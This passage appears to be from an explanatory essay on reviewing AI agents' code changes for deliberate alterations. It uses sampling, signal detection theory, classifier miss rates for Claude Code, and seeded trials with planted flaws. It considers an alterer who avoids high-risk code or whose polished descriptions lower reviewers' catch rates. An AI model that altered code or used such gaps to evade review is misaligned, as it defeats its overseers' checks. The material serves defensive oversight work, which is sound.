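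The random part of the review matters because whoever makes the alterations may know the rule for choosing which code to review. If they avoid the high-risk code, the reviewer still catches about 21% of the alterations, whereas a team that reads only high-risk code would catch none.

Sampling works better against someone who alters many changes. With a 29% chance of catching each alteration, a reviewer has about a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten, if the chances are independent. The chances probably aren't quite independent, since similar alterations are hard to recognize for similar reasons. But a single catch is enough to make the team search its response logs for the others.

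Bodkin and colleagues instead propose sampling work to check whether the people responsible understand it. An independent auditor selects a piece of work, and those people have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, any release that depends on it has to wait. The proposal is for AI laboratories, but a smaller team could adapt it by asking the developer why the pagination fix no longer needs a page limit.

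### Sensitivity and the threshold for an alarm

A reviewer can catch more alterations by getting better at distinguishing them from sound changes, or by flagging more diffs overall. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. In its model, the reviewer feels some level of suspicion about each diff, higher on average for altered diffs, and flags the diff when that suspicion passes a threshold.

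If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of diff, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(h) − z(f).

Here h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p below it. A reviewer who can't tell the two kinds apart has a d′ of 0. With 80% hits and 5% false alarms, d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49.

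Suppose this reviewer gets tired of false alarms and raises the threshold until they flag only 1% of sound diffs. Sensitivity is still 2.49, but the hit rate falls to 56%. Someone comparing only the hit rates might conclude that the reviewer had lost skill.

Because alterations are rare, most alarms are false, and a reviewer may prefer the higher threshold because it raises fewer of them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 diffs are altered. With the original threshold, the reviewer raises about 508 alarms, of which 8 are right. With the higher threshold, the reviewer raises about 106, of which 5 or 6 are right. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, using the original threshold takes 67 more hours and catches two or three more alterations.

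Whether that is worth it depends on the harm an alteration could do. The reviewer should flag a diff when the evidence is more than

((1 − b) / b) × (C_f / C_m)

times as likely to come from an altered diff as from a sound one. Here b is the base rate, C_f is the cost of a false alarm and C_m is the cost of a miss. If 1 diff in 1,000 is altered and a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, the ratio is about 10. For a d′ of 2.49, this means flagging 1.5% of sound diffs and catching 62% of altered ones. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, it is worth flagging 11% of sound diffs to catch 89%. A team might reasonably use the lower threshold for the code that handles payments and the higher one for the documentation.

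Some changes improve sensitivity as well. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. A second stage, which reasons about the actions the first flagged, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second stage did more than raise the threshold. Reaching the same false-alarm rate with a higher threshold alone would have left a hit rate of about 59% instead of 83%. These estimates are rough because there were only 52 harmful actions and the harmless ones came from a separate dataset.

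### Why reviewers miss rare alterations

The rarer a target is, the less likely each alarm is to be right, and the worse people seem to be at noticing it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images cluttered with other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

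In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that people missed more targets when targets were rare, mainly because they needed more evidence before reporting one. They could still tell images with targets from images without them.

Some of the misses may also be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their previous answer, and the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared in their task. A reviewer can withdraw an approval before a merge, but not after an approved command has run.

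In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This reading task is closer to code review than searching a picture for a tool is, but a reviewer has the harder job of recognizing flaws that may not resemble any they have seen before.

The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial fits the same pattern. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another. The tester may also be tired, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the effect of fatigue from that of expectation.

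In the 2007 research on visual search, short practice periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback also led people to keep a better threshold afterwards, when targets were rare again. Planting flaws in code review might have a similar benefit, in addition to measuring how many the reviewers find.

### A trial with planted flaws

A team can run this kind of trial, called a seeded trial, on its own reviewers. Team members should know that trials take place, but not when, and nobody should plant flaws in a project without its maintainers' consent.

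1. One person who won't be reviewing selects some ordinary agent changes and plants a harmless flaw in each, such as a missing limit in a feature that customers can't use yet.
2. They mark each flaw in a private list, with the exact version of the code that contains it. A mark in the code itself would give the flaw away.
3. They keep the flawed versions where the deployment system can't reach them, and set up an automatic rule that refuses to merge anything on the list.
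4. Reviewers receive these changes along with sound ones of similar size, through the usual channel and with the usual amount of time.
5. The organizer counts a hit only if the reviewer identifies the planted flaw. An objection to a sound change counts as a false alarm, once someone has confirmed that the change really is sound.
6. After each decision, the organizer tells the reviewer the result, removes the flaw and checks that it has gone.

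If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws, the hit rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%. That range is too wide to show whether reviewers find more than half of such flaws. Narrowing it to about 10 points either way takes around 92 planted flaws, so a small team should probably pool a year of results before comparing methods.

The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate because sound changes are plentiful. Ten false alarms in 200 sound changes give a rate of 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 9%. Combined with the 60% hit rate, the 5% false-alarm rate gives a d′ of 1.9. If the team later tells reviewers to look harder for missing checks, and both rates rise while d′ stays the same, the instruction has only made reviewers more willing to flag changes.

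The trial will probably overstate how well the team detects real alterations. With 20 planted flaws among 220 changes, flaws are far more common than usual, and reviewers who have just found one will expect more. Planting a flaw in 1 of every 100 changes is more realistic, but a trial with 20 flaws would then require 2,000 changes. A team of ten working at the rate He and colleagues measured in April 2026 would need four to five months.

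If the organizer plants only well-known mistakes, the result will overstate how well the team detects flaws. The organizer should also delete some checks, plant some flaws in the lines that the request was supposed to change, and report the results for each kind of flaw separately.

### Isolating the effect of polish

A seeded trial measures how many planted flaws reviewers catch, but not whether a polished explanation makes them catch fewer. Testing for that effect means giving every reviewer the same flaw and varying only the explanation.

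In the pagination example, every participant would receive the same request and the same diff. A random half would see the plain description, and the rest would see the one that adds "simplify parameter handling". Each person would review only one flawed change, because someone who has found a planted flaw will look for others.

The polished description is also longer, so to control for length, a third group could read an equally long description that gives more detail about the repeated order but leaves out the parameters. Testing several flaws would show whether the result holds beyond page limits. The researchers should also record whether people open the description or the diff first.

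The trial also needs sound changes with both plain and polished descriptions. Suppose reviewers given plain descriptions catch 60% of the flaws and flag 10% of the sound changes, for a d′ of about 1.5. With polished descriptions, they catch only 40% of the flaws. If they still flag 10% of the sound changes, d′ has fallen to about 1.0, and polish has made flawed changes harder to distinguish from sound ones. If they flag only 4%, d′ has hardly changed, and polish has made reviewers more willing to accept any change. In that case, reminding them to be suspicious could restore the original catch rate with no more false alarms than they raised with plain descriptions.

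For hit rates p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of reviewers needed in each group is roughly

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 97 reviewers per group to tell 60% from 40%, and about 388 per group to tell 60% from 50%. The third group and the sound changes would add to these totals, but Anthropic's trial had 1,053 testers, so a large company could recruit enough people.
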